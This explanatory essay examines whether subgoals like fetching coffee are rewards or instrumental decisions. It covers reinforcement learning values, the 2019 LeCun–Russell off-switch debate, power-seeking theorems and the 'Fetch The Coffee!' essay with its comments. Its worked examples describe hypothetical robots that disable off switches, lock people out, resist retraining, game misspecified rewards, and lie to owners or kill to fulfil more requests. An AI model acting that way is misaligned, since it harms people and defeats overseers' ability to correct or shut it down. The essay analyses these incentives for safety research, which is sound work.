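# Is a subgoal such as fetching coffee a reward of its own or a decision made to serve a higher objective?

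## What rewards, goals and subgoals are

A subgoal is a goal that an agent adopts as part of pursuing another goal. A common example in artificial intelligence (AI) is a household robot that is told to "fetch the coffee". Its designers may have made it earn reward for getting coffee, as with the robot that AI researchers debated publicly in 2019. Or they may have given it a higher objective, such as fulfilling people's requests, and it takes on the task of fetching coffee because someone has just asked for some.

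As long as all goes well, an observer couldn't tell the coffee robot from the request robot, because both walk to the kitchen, fill a cup and bring it back. But suppose the person who ordered the coffee calls out halfway through that they no longer want anything. The coffee robot still earns its reward by delivering the cup, while the request robot now gains nothing by doing so. The difference is where the coffee's worth comes from. There are exact terms for this in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward.

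### A kitchen with four states

The basic model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. "Markov" means that each state must contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, builds most of its theory on this model.

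In a simple example, a robot in a small kitchen is either at the desk with empty hands, beside the coffee machine, carrying a full cup, or done, with the coffee delivered. In each of the first three states, it can take the next step of the errand or stay where it is. The reward function, which assigns a number to each state or step, assigns 10 to the step that delivers the coffee and 0 to everything else. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every state, such as "walk to the machine, fill the cup, carry it back" or "stay at the desk".

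The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy. Later rewards usually count for less, so this example multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay. Under the errand policy, a robot holding the cup collects 10 on its next step, so that state has a value of 10. At the machine, the robot is one step further from the reward, so the value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. At the desk, it is another step away, so the value is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. These calculations use the Bellman equation, in which a state's value equals the reward expected on the next step plus the discounted value of the state expected after it.

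| State | Reward on arrival | Value from there onward |
|---|---|---|
| At the desk, empty-handed | 0 | 8.1 |
| Beside the machine | 0 | 9 |
| Carrying a full cup | 0 | 10 |
| Coffee delivered (end) | 10 | 0 |

Standing beside the coffee machine gives no reward but has a value of 9. In the last row, the robot receives the whole reward on arrival, and the value afterwards is zero because no more reward follows. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Introduction* calls rewards primary and values secondary, since values are predictions of reward, but adds that an agent has to choose its actions by value. A robot that considered only the next reward would have no reason to leave the desk, because the first step of the errand brings the same reward as standing still.

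### Means and ends

Philosophers had already drawn much the same distinction. An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps with another goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) relate these terms to reward and value. In their model, the reward function expresses a person's terminal goals, while a state that is only instrumentally useful has a high value but may have no reward. They also show why behaviour alone may not reveal whether a goal is terminal or instrumental. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, a helpful assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

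Instrumental values do not add up to the total reward. The three values on the way to the coffee sum to 8.1 + 9 + 10 = 27.1, but the whole errand yields one cup and one reward of 10. Each value is that same 10, discounted by how far away it is. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in an online reference work, explains this in terms of cause and effect. Terminal value normally belongs to a single event regardless of what happens later, whereas instrumental value depends on an event's expected future, so summing it over many events may count the same good several times.

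Rewarding a subgoal directly can keep an agent from achieving the higher objective. Suppose designers give the robot a reward of 1 for every step it waits at the machine, because reaching the machine is useful. Waiting forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10, while filling the cup is worth 9. The robot stays beside the machine and never delivers the coffee, although the new reward is only a tenth of the reward for delivery. The new reward is separate from the reward for delivery, and the agent pursues it whether or not it helps the higher objective. Sutton and Barto warn against this practice in their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, with chess as the example. A program should earn reward only for winning, because one that also earns reward for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them and lose the game.

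An instrumental goal also lapses when it stops helping. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, someone wants chocolate, so they want to drive to the supermarket, and they pocket the car keys. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate, they put the keys back and need no separate act of will to stop wanting the drive. The same applies to the robot in the kitchen. If it assigns the machine a probability *p* of working and gets only one try, standing beside the machine is worth 9*p*. That value is 9 when *p* = 1, but it is 0 once the robot learns that the machine is broken, and the robot then has no reason to walk there. The reward function is unchanged, and the instrumental value has changed only because the robot's belief about the machine has. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, calls this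 sort of dependence by Aristotle's term "hypothetical necessity", which means that a thing is necessary only on the supposition that some end is to be reached.

The coffee robot described so far gets a reward of 10 for delivering the cup, whether or not the person still wants coffee. The request robot gets the 10 only if the request still stands when the cup arrives. If the person cancels while the robot is on its way back, the value of carrying the cup falls from 10 to 0 for the request robot but stays at 10 for the coffee robot.

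A first answer is that the request robot's subgoal is both a goal and a decision, depending on the level of description. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a study of what it means to be in control of something, describes subgoals in general this way. At the higher level, the agent decides to set a subgoal and can reverse that decision, while at the lower level, where the work gets done, the subgoal is the goal. The coffee robot has no higher level at which it could drop its goal.

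Walking to the coffee machine is a means to fulfilling the request, while handing over the coffee is what fulfills it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the corresponding human attitude a "realizer desire", which is a desire for something that would count as an instance of what one wants for its own sake. Like a means, a realizer stops serving the goal if the request is withdrawn, because handing over the coffee would no longer fulfill a request. But an agent that picks a bad means is mistaken about what its actions will cause, while one that picks a bad realizer is mistaken about what counts as achieving its goal.

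### Two places for an error

All of this assumes that the reward function expresses what people want, but often it does not. The reward the agent actually gets is called the proxy reward, to distinguish it from the true reward, which would express what people want. Reward misspecification is a difference between the two that makes optimizing the proxy produce results people do not want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise test, under which a proxy is misspecified when it fails to rank outcomes in the same order as the true reward. Giving the robot a reward of 20 for coffee when the true reward is 10 does no harm if every other reward is also doubled, because the ranking stays the same.

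Rankings can go wrong in several ways. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), whose experiments used nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments, sorts them into three types:

- Misweighting: the proxy covers the right things in the wrong proportions. A coffee robot might gain so much for speed that a spill hardly matters.
- Wrong ontology: the proxy uses different things to capture the same concept, such as the weight on a desk sensor in place of a person having coffee to drink.
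- Wrong scope: the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area. The study's own example is a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes the congestion onto local streets.

When an agent has a higher objective and subtasks beneath it, such an error can enter in two places. One is the higher objective itself. Suppose the designers meant the robot to fulfil requests, but the reward function counts requests that the household's software marks as closed. The robot may then choose its subtasks flawlessly and still serve the wrong end, for example by closing a request without fetching anything.

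*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a recent experiment of this form, in which an agent cleaned a small simulated grid and a cheap sensor's report could differ from what the agent had actually accomplished. The agent, a neural network that learns to estimate the value of each action, trained on the sensor's report alone. It found two ways to exploit the difference without help from the researchers. Penalizing those exploits removed them from the final policy and restored much of the real performance. But the researchers had already seen the exploits they penalized, and the designers of a real household robot may not know them in advance.

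An agent with the right objective can also go wrong when it turns that objective into a subtask. "Fetch the coffee" doesn't specify which coffee, from where, how soon, or at whose expense. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She presumably wants to drink a cup soon, not just own one someday. Even so, she could fairly protest if the tea were stale, laced with arsenic, or brought by a robber. No order lists all such conditions. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) makes a similar argument about instructions to language models. What the user types leaves out some of what they intend, including constraints they assumed and alternatives they had already rejected. An agent that follows the words but violates the intention is then treating the order itself as a proxy reward, even if its training was faultless.

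Knowing the higher goal does not settle the matter either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that a higher-level goal does not always fully determine what happens below it. Suppose a delivery company wants its parcels delivered and pays drivers a bonus for scanning each barcode at the right address. A driver can scan the code and keep the parcel. The company's goal was sound, but the company introduced a fault when it turned that goal into something to check. A subgoal can also stop serving its goal when circumstances change. A tourist stuck in heavy traffic may keep trying to catch a particular flight because that was the right plan in the morning, even though a later flight would now save the holiday.

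How far an agent can recover from an error depends on whether the error is in a subgoal or in the objective. If the request robot brings stale coffee and then finds out that it is stale, its objective gives it a reason to go back, because the person didn't ask for stale coffee. To notice such errors, the robot has to keep checking the errand against the objective while it works. A robot whose objective is to close requests would have no reason to go back, whatever it learned about the coffee. The coffee robot is in a similar position. Its designers put coffee into the reward function, so any mistake they made about what "coffee" covers is a mistake in the objective, and the robot has no higher objective to correct it against.

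### Strategies that harden into goals

The argument so far divides an agent's goals into means and ends. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that the goals of real minds divide so neatly, and compares minds to genomes. The genes for chlorophyll in plants almost never change, because they came early and later genes came to depend on them, so replacing them now would break too much. One could call these genes "terminal" and the rest "instrumental", since the rest evolve in whatever ways help to pass the chlorophyll genes on. That description would even lead to correct predictions, though nothing in evolution aims at preserving chlorophyll. Ngo thinks human values grow in the same way. People start with a few early values and develop strategies for satisfying them, and those strategies become fixed and lead to further strategies. It would then be more accurate to ask which goals have power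 over which others, and which are easiest to replace, than to ask which are terminal.

Ngo's picture seems right about much of human life, and even Yudkowsky, whose essay sharply distinguishes means from ends, concedes that the human brain doesn't keep them separate. But as a complete account, it has trouble with some ordinary facts. Many people work for decades at jobs they never come to love, so strategies do not always harden into goals. People also like some things the first time they try them, with no earlier goal that those things served. And a simple test still separates means from ends, whatever their history. Someone who eats spinach only for health will stop on learning that it is not healthy, while someone who likes the taste will carry on. On Ngo's picture, though, the result may be a matter of degree, since a person might need far more evidence to give up a thirty-year habit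 than a week-old one.

Trained systems can fail the spinach test too. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests, which required keys. The agent came to pursue the keys as well as the chests, and where keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. The line between reward and value is exact in an MDP because the designers write down the reward function, but a trained agent may still pursue for its own sake something that was only a means to reward.

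## A robot rewarded only for fetching coffee

The coffee robot became well known through an argument on Facebook. On 26 September 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, posted a link to *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written for Scientific American. They argued that people expect intelligent machines to seize power because intelligence and dominance went together in our evolution as primates. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

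A commenter replied that an AI told to make money on the stock market would resist shutdown anyway, because shutdown would stop it from making money. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, then formalized this reply as an MDP. Russell had used the coffee example against LeCun in Vanity Fair in 2017, and LeCun still remembered it. Zador, IBM AI researcher Francesca Rossi, and deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also joined the discussion. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread.

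### The button

In Russell's MDP, the agent's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A "human" has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell claims that the optimal policy necessarily includes pressing the button, even if the agent has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

Suppose the coffee is worth a reward of 1, with no discount for delay, and there is a probability of 0.01 that the person switches the robot off before the cup arrives. Suppose also that the button that disables the person always works and carries no penalty. The robot gets 1 if it presses the button and an expected reward of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 if it doesn't, so the optimal policy is to disable the person for a gain of 0.01. More generally, if the probability of being switched off is *p*, the expected reward without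 pressing is 1 − *p*, so pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero.

Staying on is useful to the robot only as a means of fetching coffee, and how useful depends on how likely the person is to switch it off. If the person has a 0.01 chance of switching the robot off at each of 100 steps, the robot finishes the errand with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Disabling the off button would therefore raise the expected number of cups delivered by about 0.63.

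Russell and three colleagues had already published a more general version of this comparison in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016). The paper describes a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person's permission. Acting has a payoff of *U* and being off has a payoff of 0. If the person gives permission with a fixed probability *q*, whatever the value of *U*, then waiting is worth *qU*, which is never better than the larger of *U* and 0. The coffee robot is the case where *U* = 1 and *q* = 0.99. Because the person's decision doesn't depend on *U*, it gives the robot no more information about *U* than a bolt of lightning would. The paper instead proposes a robot that is unsure of its objective, so that a person's attempt to switch it off counts as evidence about what people want.

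### What the button costs

This result assumes that pressing the button carries no penalty. If pressing it subtracts *c* from the reward, the robot gets 1 − *c* for pressing and 0.99 for not pressing, so it presses if *c* is below 0.01 and doesn't if *c* is above 0.01. For example, it presses at a penalty of 0.005, which leaves a reward of 0.995, but not at 0.02, which leaves 0.98.

But the designers can't choose that penalty without knowing how likely the person is to switch the robot off. If that probability rises to 0.05, a penalty of 0.02 no longer deters the robot, because pressing is worth 0.98 and not pressing is worth only 0.95. In general, the robot presses whenever *c* is smaller than the probability of switch-off times the value of the coffee. A penalty greater than the value of the coffee will always deter it, since no probability exceeds 1.

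A delay can also keep the robot from pressing the button. Suppose pressing it takes one step, and the robot discounts rewards by 0.9 per step, as in the kitchen with four states. The cup then arrives a step late and loses a tenth of its value, while ignoring the button loses only a hundredth, so the robot ignores it. "However small" therefore holds only if pressing the button carries no penalty and takes no time, or if the robot doesn't discount later rewards.

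LeCun claimed in the thread that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in objectives do. That is true in this kitchen, where staying on is worth 0.01 and the coffee is worth 1. But even a weak motive determines the choice when no other motive opposes it. LeCun's evidence was that orangutans, which live mostly alone, don't try to dominate one another. This suggests that a mind can be intelligent without seeking dominance, but it doesn't show whether the machines people build will seek it.

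### A penalty for harming the person

LeCun's main reply was that only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. He compared the concern to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, when nobody would leave out the brakes. Rossi likewise thought it would be odd to build a robot able to kill without also giving it priorities that put a person's life above coffee.

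Suppose the designers add a penalty of 100 for harming the person. Pressing the button now yields 1 − 100 = −99, so the robot won't press it. But the person may still switch the robot off, and the robot still gains from anything else that makes this less likely. The table lists some of the robot's other options, with invented but plausible numbers.

| What the robot does | Chance of delivering the coffee | Cost | Expected total |
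|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the button and harms the person | 1 | 100 | −99 |
| Leaves the person and the switch alone | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Lies to the person so that they leave the room | 0.997 | 0 | 0.997 |
| Disconnects its own off switch | 1 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| Locks the kitchen door behind it | 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The robot locks the door. If the designers penalize locking doors, it disconnects its off switch, and if they penalize that too, it lies. Zador unintentionally gave Russell another example when he wrote that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is also something "we are trying to avoid". Richard Mallah, another participant, said that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective, and that companies have commercial reasons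 to release AI before they have got it right.

One could try to cover every case at once by giving the robot a reward of 1 if the person switches it off. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, the same as pressing it, so the robot has no reason to resist. But if the robot also gets the reward for switching itself off, it can do so at the desk and collect 1 without fetching anything. If it gets the reward only when the person switches it off, any reward above 1 gives it a reason to provoke the person. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, earlier work on this problem got no further than a robot that is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

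LeCun is right that a large enough penalty removes any danger the designers have thought of and described correctly. But the coffee robot has an incentive to stay on by any means available, so the designers need a description that covers every way it could do so.

### After the cup arrives

LeCun also pointed out that the robot's motive for self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that people can then turn it off. The motive does disappear in Russell's MDP, since no reward remains after delivery. But the robot presses the button before delivery, so the person may no longer be able to turn it off afterward.

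The reply also depends on there being only one cup. Suppose the robot fetches an endless series of cups, earning 1 for the first and 0.9 times as much for each cup as for the one before. The person has a 0.01 chance of switching it off before each cup, and pressing the button once removes that risk permanently. The robot can expect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, if it presses the button and about 9.08 if it doesn't. Pressing is now worth 0.92 of a cup, roughly ninety times as much as before, so a penalty that protected the person from a robot with a single errand may no longer be large enough. Giving robots short tasks with a clear end therefore helps, but it doesn't remove the incentive to press the button before the task is finished.

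### Correcting the objective later

If designers can't foresee every loophole, perhaps they can close them as they appear. LeCun compared this to how people correct one another through education and law, and expected it to be much easier with machines, since engineers can change a machine's objective directly.

Rossi had asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with our values. Russell replied that we do so all the time, citing social media feeds that select content to maximize clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, because Facebook had stopped when clicks turned out to be the wrong objective, and by then it had put that objective into a system that wasn't especially clever but reached billions of people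 for hours every day. He added that the feed was presumably still optimizing some fixed objective, inside a corporation that exists to maximize profit and that nobody can switch off. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since bad side effects had emerged and the company had taken measures against them.

Both of them can cite the feed as evidence. A competent company gave a powerful system a bad objective, which LeCun had said only fools would do, and the company later replaced that objective. But the replacement was easy partly because the feed had no means of stopping the engineers. LeCun made a similar observation about the AI of 2019, which was trained in advance and then carried out its task without regard to the objective. That description fits less well now. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes language agents that take an objective from a user,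 form a plan, carry it out and revise it in response to what happens.

A coffee robot that can plan has the same reason to resist correction as to resist shutdown. Suppose there is a 0.01 chance that the owner, instead of switching the robot off, rewrites its reward function so that it fetches tea. Its present reward function gives no reward for fetching tea, so its expected reward is 0.99 if it allows the change and 1 if it prevents it. The robot is not corrigible, and LeCun's remedy works only if people give the robot a reason to accept changes or deny it the means to resist them.

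Towards the end, LeCun proposed as common ground that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and do so whenever bad effects emerge. LeCun also wanted part of the objective to be trainable through simple interaction, much as parents teach children, an idea LeCun used again in a later design for autonomous machines. They still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building something very powerful whose objective nobody could change. Bengio thought LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell wouldn't accept the remaining risk. Bengio also worried that as agents grow more powerful, mistakes in their objectives do more damage and leave people less time to react.

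### Whether harming people is a good plan

Zador doubted that switching off the human would be the best plan, because people might retaliate or build protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robots. He compared Russell's solution to answering 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4. That answer is correct but not natural or likely.

If pressing the button brings a probability *r* that someone retaliates by destroying the robot before it delivers the coffee, pressing is worth 1 − *r*, and the robot leaves the button alone once *r* is more than 0.01. Zador is probably right about a weak robot among people who can defend themselves. But this protection lasts only while people can retaliate, and the worry was about machines that might outmatch them. Protector robots would raise *r*, but they would need objectives too, and Bengio took Russell's worry to be that those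 objectives could also be wrong, in machines that carry weapons.

Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem. In the MDP Russell defined, pressing the button is optimal, just as 2 + 2 is 4 whatever the answer would be with a 3 in it. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't show that real robots will face that problem. Zador's comparison doesn't show that they won't. Violent plans may be a tiny share of all the plans that get the coffee delivered, but an optimizing agent chooses the plan with the highest total, however rare it is. In the table above, that plan was to lock the owner out of the kitchen.

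### From one robot to most goals

Russell's MDP proves that a fixed reward for an ordinary task is enough to give an agent an incentive to avoid shutdown. This refutes the claim that such an incentive has to come from a built-in instinct. But the MDP has only one reward function, which Russell chose, so it can't show how common the incentive is.

The claim that the incentive is common is called instrumental convergence. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that most highly capable AI systems would have reasons to preserve themselves, keep their current goals and gather resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain instrumental goals, because those goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares,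 2016) models the pursuit of resources by an agent in a universe of separate regions. If the agent has no preferences about a region, it strips that region of resources whenever doing so yields a net gain. Even an agent that places some value on the region where humans live may interfere with it.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who was trying to prove a version of the thesis when the Facebook debate broke out, later called the debate really confused. Turner thought none of the participants saw that they should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, given a particular environment and our beliefs about the objective an AI might have. We can't answer that with one worked example or by observing that designers would have to be stupid.

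In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) examine how often avoiding shutdown is optimal across different reward functions. Suppose a robot must end up in one of four places and stay there for good: switched off, in the kitchen, in the hall or at the desk. Four different rewards can be assigned to these places in 24 ways, each giving a different reward function. Being off has the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the optimal policy avoids the off switch. With 99 other places to end up, being off is best in only 1 case out of 100. Their theorem covers much more complicated environments. For any reward function, agents maximizing their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown under most of the ways of reassigning its rewards to different states.

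The theorem applies to optimal policies in finite MDPs, but the paper notes that real policies are rarely optimal and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. A footnote in the revised paper adds that the argument assumes a trained agent's goals resemble its reward function, which is sometimes roughly true and sometimes not. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the counting argument to trained agents in new situations. Under simplifying assumptions, if an agent would accept shutdown, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some other state it could settle in makes it avoid shutdown.

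The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such counts predict anything. His *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) replaces the off state with a "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. With 97 such states beside the kitchen, the hall and the desk, 97% of the orderings favour Dreamland. If the count is a good guide to behaviour, offering robots a Dreamland is an easy fix. If a sensible robot would instead value all 97 states alike because they are much the same, the number of states doesn't matter, and the count gives no reason to expect resistance to shutdown either.

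*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a later paper by Thorstad, applies the same doubt to people. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. If one shuffled that person's values at random among the four options, most of the results would favour a crime, but this is no reason to expect one, because neither upbringing nor training shuffles values at random. Thorstad also separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will do so to the point of catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, yet Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, because other things matter too. The robot in Russell's MDP does whatever helps it fetch coffee because it is rewarded for nothing else.

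These objections are convincing against using the count as a forecast, but they don't affect Russell's example, which involves no counting. The example also extends, without any claim about most reward functions, to any reward that a robot can earn only while it is on, if being off gives it zero reward. If the task is worth *V* and preventing shutdown doesn't reduce that reward, preventing it is worth *V* and allowing it is worth (1 − *p*)*V*, whether the task is fetching coffee, doing laundry or getting clicks. Designers find such simple, single-task rewards the easiest to write. Tarsney sees some truth in the wider thesis that power is useful for most goals, but argues that it often predicts little, because without knowing an agent's goals one often can't tell which of its options gives it more power. In Tarsney's view, the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining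 near-absolute power.

Thorstad also argues that advanced agents may not have such simple rewards. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, on the ground that the aim was to save lives. This shows that the model could recognize the instruction's purpose, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a model will do when it has a task to finish. *Fetch The Coffee!* had challenged Russell's premise similarly a month after the debate, by treating the coffee as a task that serves a higher objective, as it does for the request robot.

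## A servant whose objective is to fulfil requests

*Fetch The Coffee!* is a short essay that matthewp posted on 26 October 2019 to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI (LessWrong, 2019). In matthewp's view, LeCun defended himself badly in the Facebook debate, but his replies contained the beginnings of a better defence. Developing that defence means asking what sort of machine is meant to fetch the coffee.

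### Two machines in one example

One candidate is what matthewp calls the "Javan Roomba", a robot like the Roomba vacuum cleaner but with a cup holder on top. It rolls over when someone says "Fetch the coffee!" Its programmers have fixed almost all of its behaviour in advance and left perhaps one or two details to training, such as how close it needs to get to the person. It can't freeze the coffee to prevent spills, because it wasn't built to freeze things. It may occasionally splash hot coffee on someone's ankle, but matthewp sees no serious danger in it.

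The other candidate, the "Promethean Servant", has no built-in knowledge of coffee. Its designers built in much more general capacities, such as the ability to learn a language and an intuitive grasp of how objects behave. It can respond to requests that nobody trained it for, such as to ask Sandra whether the two o'clock meeting is still on, or to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

In matthewp's view, Russell's MDP makes readers think of a Javan Roomba and a servant at once. The agent in the MDP is a Javan Roomba, and pressing the button that switches off the human is just one of its available actions. But the MDP's labels are English phrases, so readers imagine a servant that understands the order and kills someone anyway.

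In the comments matthewp illustrated this with a formula. Suppose a robot chooses only an angle θ, which takes it to the point *x*(θ), and its target is at *y*. It can minimize (*y* − *x*(θ))² by steering straight at the target. If it also has a button that zaps obstacles without penalty, the solution is to steer at the target and hold the button down. Such a robot would harm anyone in its path, as factory machinery would, but it would never plan to take over anything. Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout, replied that this robot isn't a far-sighted maximizer of reward. One that could compute a far-sighted optimal policy, using a model close enough to the real world, would take over. matthewp thought this conclusion depended heavily on that assumption. Both are right about the machine they describe, but the MDP doesn't show which of the two people will build.

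A commenter called Isnasene objected that the Javan Roomba is safe because people can go through everything it might do and put it somewhere they can foresee the consequences, not because it is hard-coded. The same robot would be very dangerous on a floor with a pressure plate that launches nuclear missiles.

### What the servant has to work out

The essay lists more than a dozen questions that "fetch the coffee" leaves open, along with the answers a competent servant would have to find for itself. These are some of them:

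| Question | The servant's answer |
|---|---|
| Whose coffee? | The requester's |
| When? | Now, unless the context suggests otherwise |
| How much? | Enough for one person, probably about 275 ml |
| Dry or dissolved in water? | Dissolved, unless the context suggests otherwise |
| May it be frozen to avoid spills? | No |
| By what route? | Probably not via Timbuktu |
| Would downloading a picture of coffee do? | No, though it would save battery |

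The servant, like the request robot, takes on the errand only because someone has asked. It then formulates the errand as a smaller decision problem and has to infer from the words and the situation what would count as success. Such inferences are seldom certain, and matthewp finds it hard to see how anyone could design a servant that was not at least somewhat unsure what the order meant. Russell had proposed uncertainty about the objective as a safeguard, though whether it makes a robot defer to people is a separate question.

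The essay then adds the question of whether the coffee has been fetched successfully if fetching it kills someone. Russell's story needs a servant that gets this answer wrong and the others right, although all of them draw on the same understanding. matthewp asks whether, among all the designs that would give the intended answers to most of the questions without hard-coding, it would be easier to find one that also avoids killing people or one that doesn't. A servant that behaves as intended everywhere except here seems to matthewp more complicated, and so less likely. The best version of LeCun's case is then that it may be hard to build a general intelligence that doesn't get some safeguards "for free".

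This is a good argument about a servant that understands orders well, but a machine can be dangerous without that understanding. Another commenter imagined combining an extremely powerful learning algorithm with a rough, handwritten definition of fetching coffee. The resulting machine sends an enormous mass of caffeinated ice to the point in space where the Earth was when the machine was first turned on, and probably wipes out humanity along the way. It has an excellent grasp of physics but would fail most of the questions in the table.

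The same commenter described a robot that learns from people's ratings of its deliveries. It is penalised for many spills in training, so it comes to dislike spilling coffee for its own sake. Training never gives it a chance to deliver faster by killing someone, so it acquires no aversion to killing. matthewp replied that this robot was more like a self-driving car that might hit someone because of inadequate testing, and that it was unclear how many of the questions it could answer from general understanding. That reply is fair, but it narrows the claim to robots with general understanding, which may extend a safeguard to situations that training never covered even where a habit learned from penalties may not.

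### The danger is in the higher objective

Isnasene's main objection was that the servant cares about fulfilling requests, not about coffee. So anything dangerous it does will be for the sake of fulfilling requests, and its good behaviour on a coffee errand is poor evidence about the rest of its behaviour.

This came up because matthewp had suggested testing the servant's understanding in advance. Anyone who understands "fetch the coffee" knows that it doesn't mean turning the building into a cafetière, even though that isn't in any dictionary. That rule could come from a general principle that doing something to an object should mainly affect that object. People could check whether the servant had the principle by giving it other orders. For instance, if it were told to kick a ball, it shouldn't turn Jupiter into a giant mechanical leg and kick the Earth.

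Isnasene agreed that a servant would explain its coffee plan if asked and would probably stick to it, since it gains from fulfilling both the request to explain and the request to fetch. But while its owner is upstairs, pleased with the explanation, the servant could be in the basement engineering a new race of beings that constantly ask for easy things. Later it would kill the people in the house to free up resources for these beings.

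The servant can fulfil more requests by serving the new beings in the basement. If a cup of coffee takes five minutes, it can fulfil 96 requests in an eight-hour day. If the new beings ask for things that take one second, it can fulfil 28,800. If the owner then asks what is going on in the basement, the servant lies, because a truthful answer would fulfil that one request but probably end the project and prevent it from fulfilling thousands more.

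Isnasene's example shows the limit of the safeguards that come with this objective. The servant may know that a delivery that kills someone isn't what the requester meant, and that it would get no reward for it. It would still kill if that meant failing one request but fulfilling a thousand others.

Better wording of the objective may not help much. Isnasene tried "satisfy requests by humans in ways that don't make them unhappy" and found that almost every word needed defining. Designers would have to say what counts as a request, who counts as human, and when the robot has "made" someone unhappy, given that its actions can affect people through long chains of causes. They would also have to decide whether "them" covers only the requester, everyone alive, or future generations as well, and whether unhappiness means, for example, a low level of dopamine or a spoken complaint. Even if the servant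 is clever enough to interpret "request" as well as "coffee", it has no higher objective that would reward it for reading "request" as its designers meant it.

The essay's author accepted that the higher objective was the right place to look for danger. But matthewp added that Russell shouldn't have called the matter trivial if the danger depends on fine points about language, competence and corrigibility.

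### Three ways to value requests

The servant matthewp had in mind seems to care about getting each order right, while Isnasene's cares about the total. "Fulfil requests" can describe either objective and at least one other.

The first possible objective is to maximize the number of requests fulfilled. Suppose the servant gets one request a day, earns a reward of 1 for fulfilling it, and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per day. Its future is then worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If it were switched off this morning, it would lose about 100, whereas the robot with a single cup to deliver would lose only 1.

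The servant has an even stronger motive to disable the off switch if the risk recurs. With a 0.01 chance of being switched off before each request, it can expect a value of about 49.7, compared with 100 if it removes the risk permanently. The gain of about 50 is some 5,000 times the 0.01 that a robot with one errand gains by pressing Russell's button. A penalty of 100 for harming the person would still deter the servant, but not at ten requests a day, when the gain rises to more than 500. The servant can increase the number of requests itself by encouraging people to ask for more, even without a new race in the basement.

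A second possible objective is to leave no request unfulfilled, so that the servant loses 1 for each request it fails to fulfil and gains nothing for the others. It no longer gains from easy requests, but it benefits when people don't make requests it might fail. If it fails one request in twenty, it expects to lose 0.05 a day, or 5 in total. It could avoid this loss by being so unpleasant that nobody asks it for anything, or by killing everyone who might ask.

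Whether this servant prefers to be on or off depends on whether it also loses 1 for each request that people make while it is off, a detail that designers might easily overlook. If it loses nothing for those requests, being off is worth 0 and staying on is worth −5, so it prefers to be off. If it does lose 1 for each, being off is worth −100, and it has nearly as strong a reason to stay on as the servant that maximizes the number of requests.

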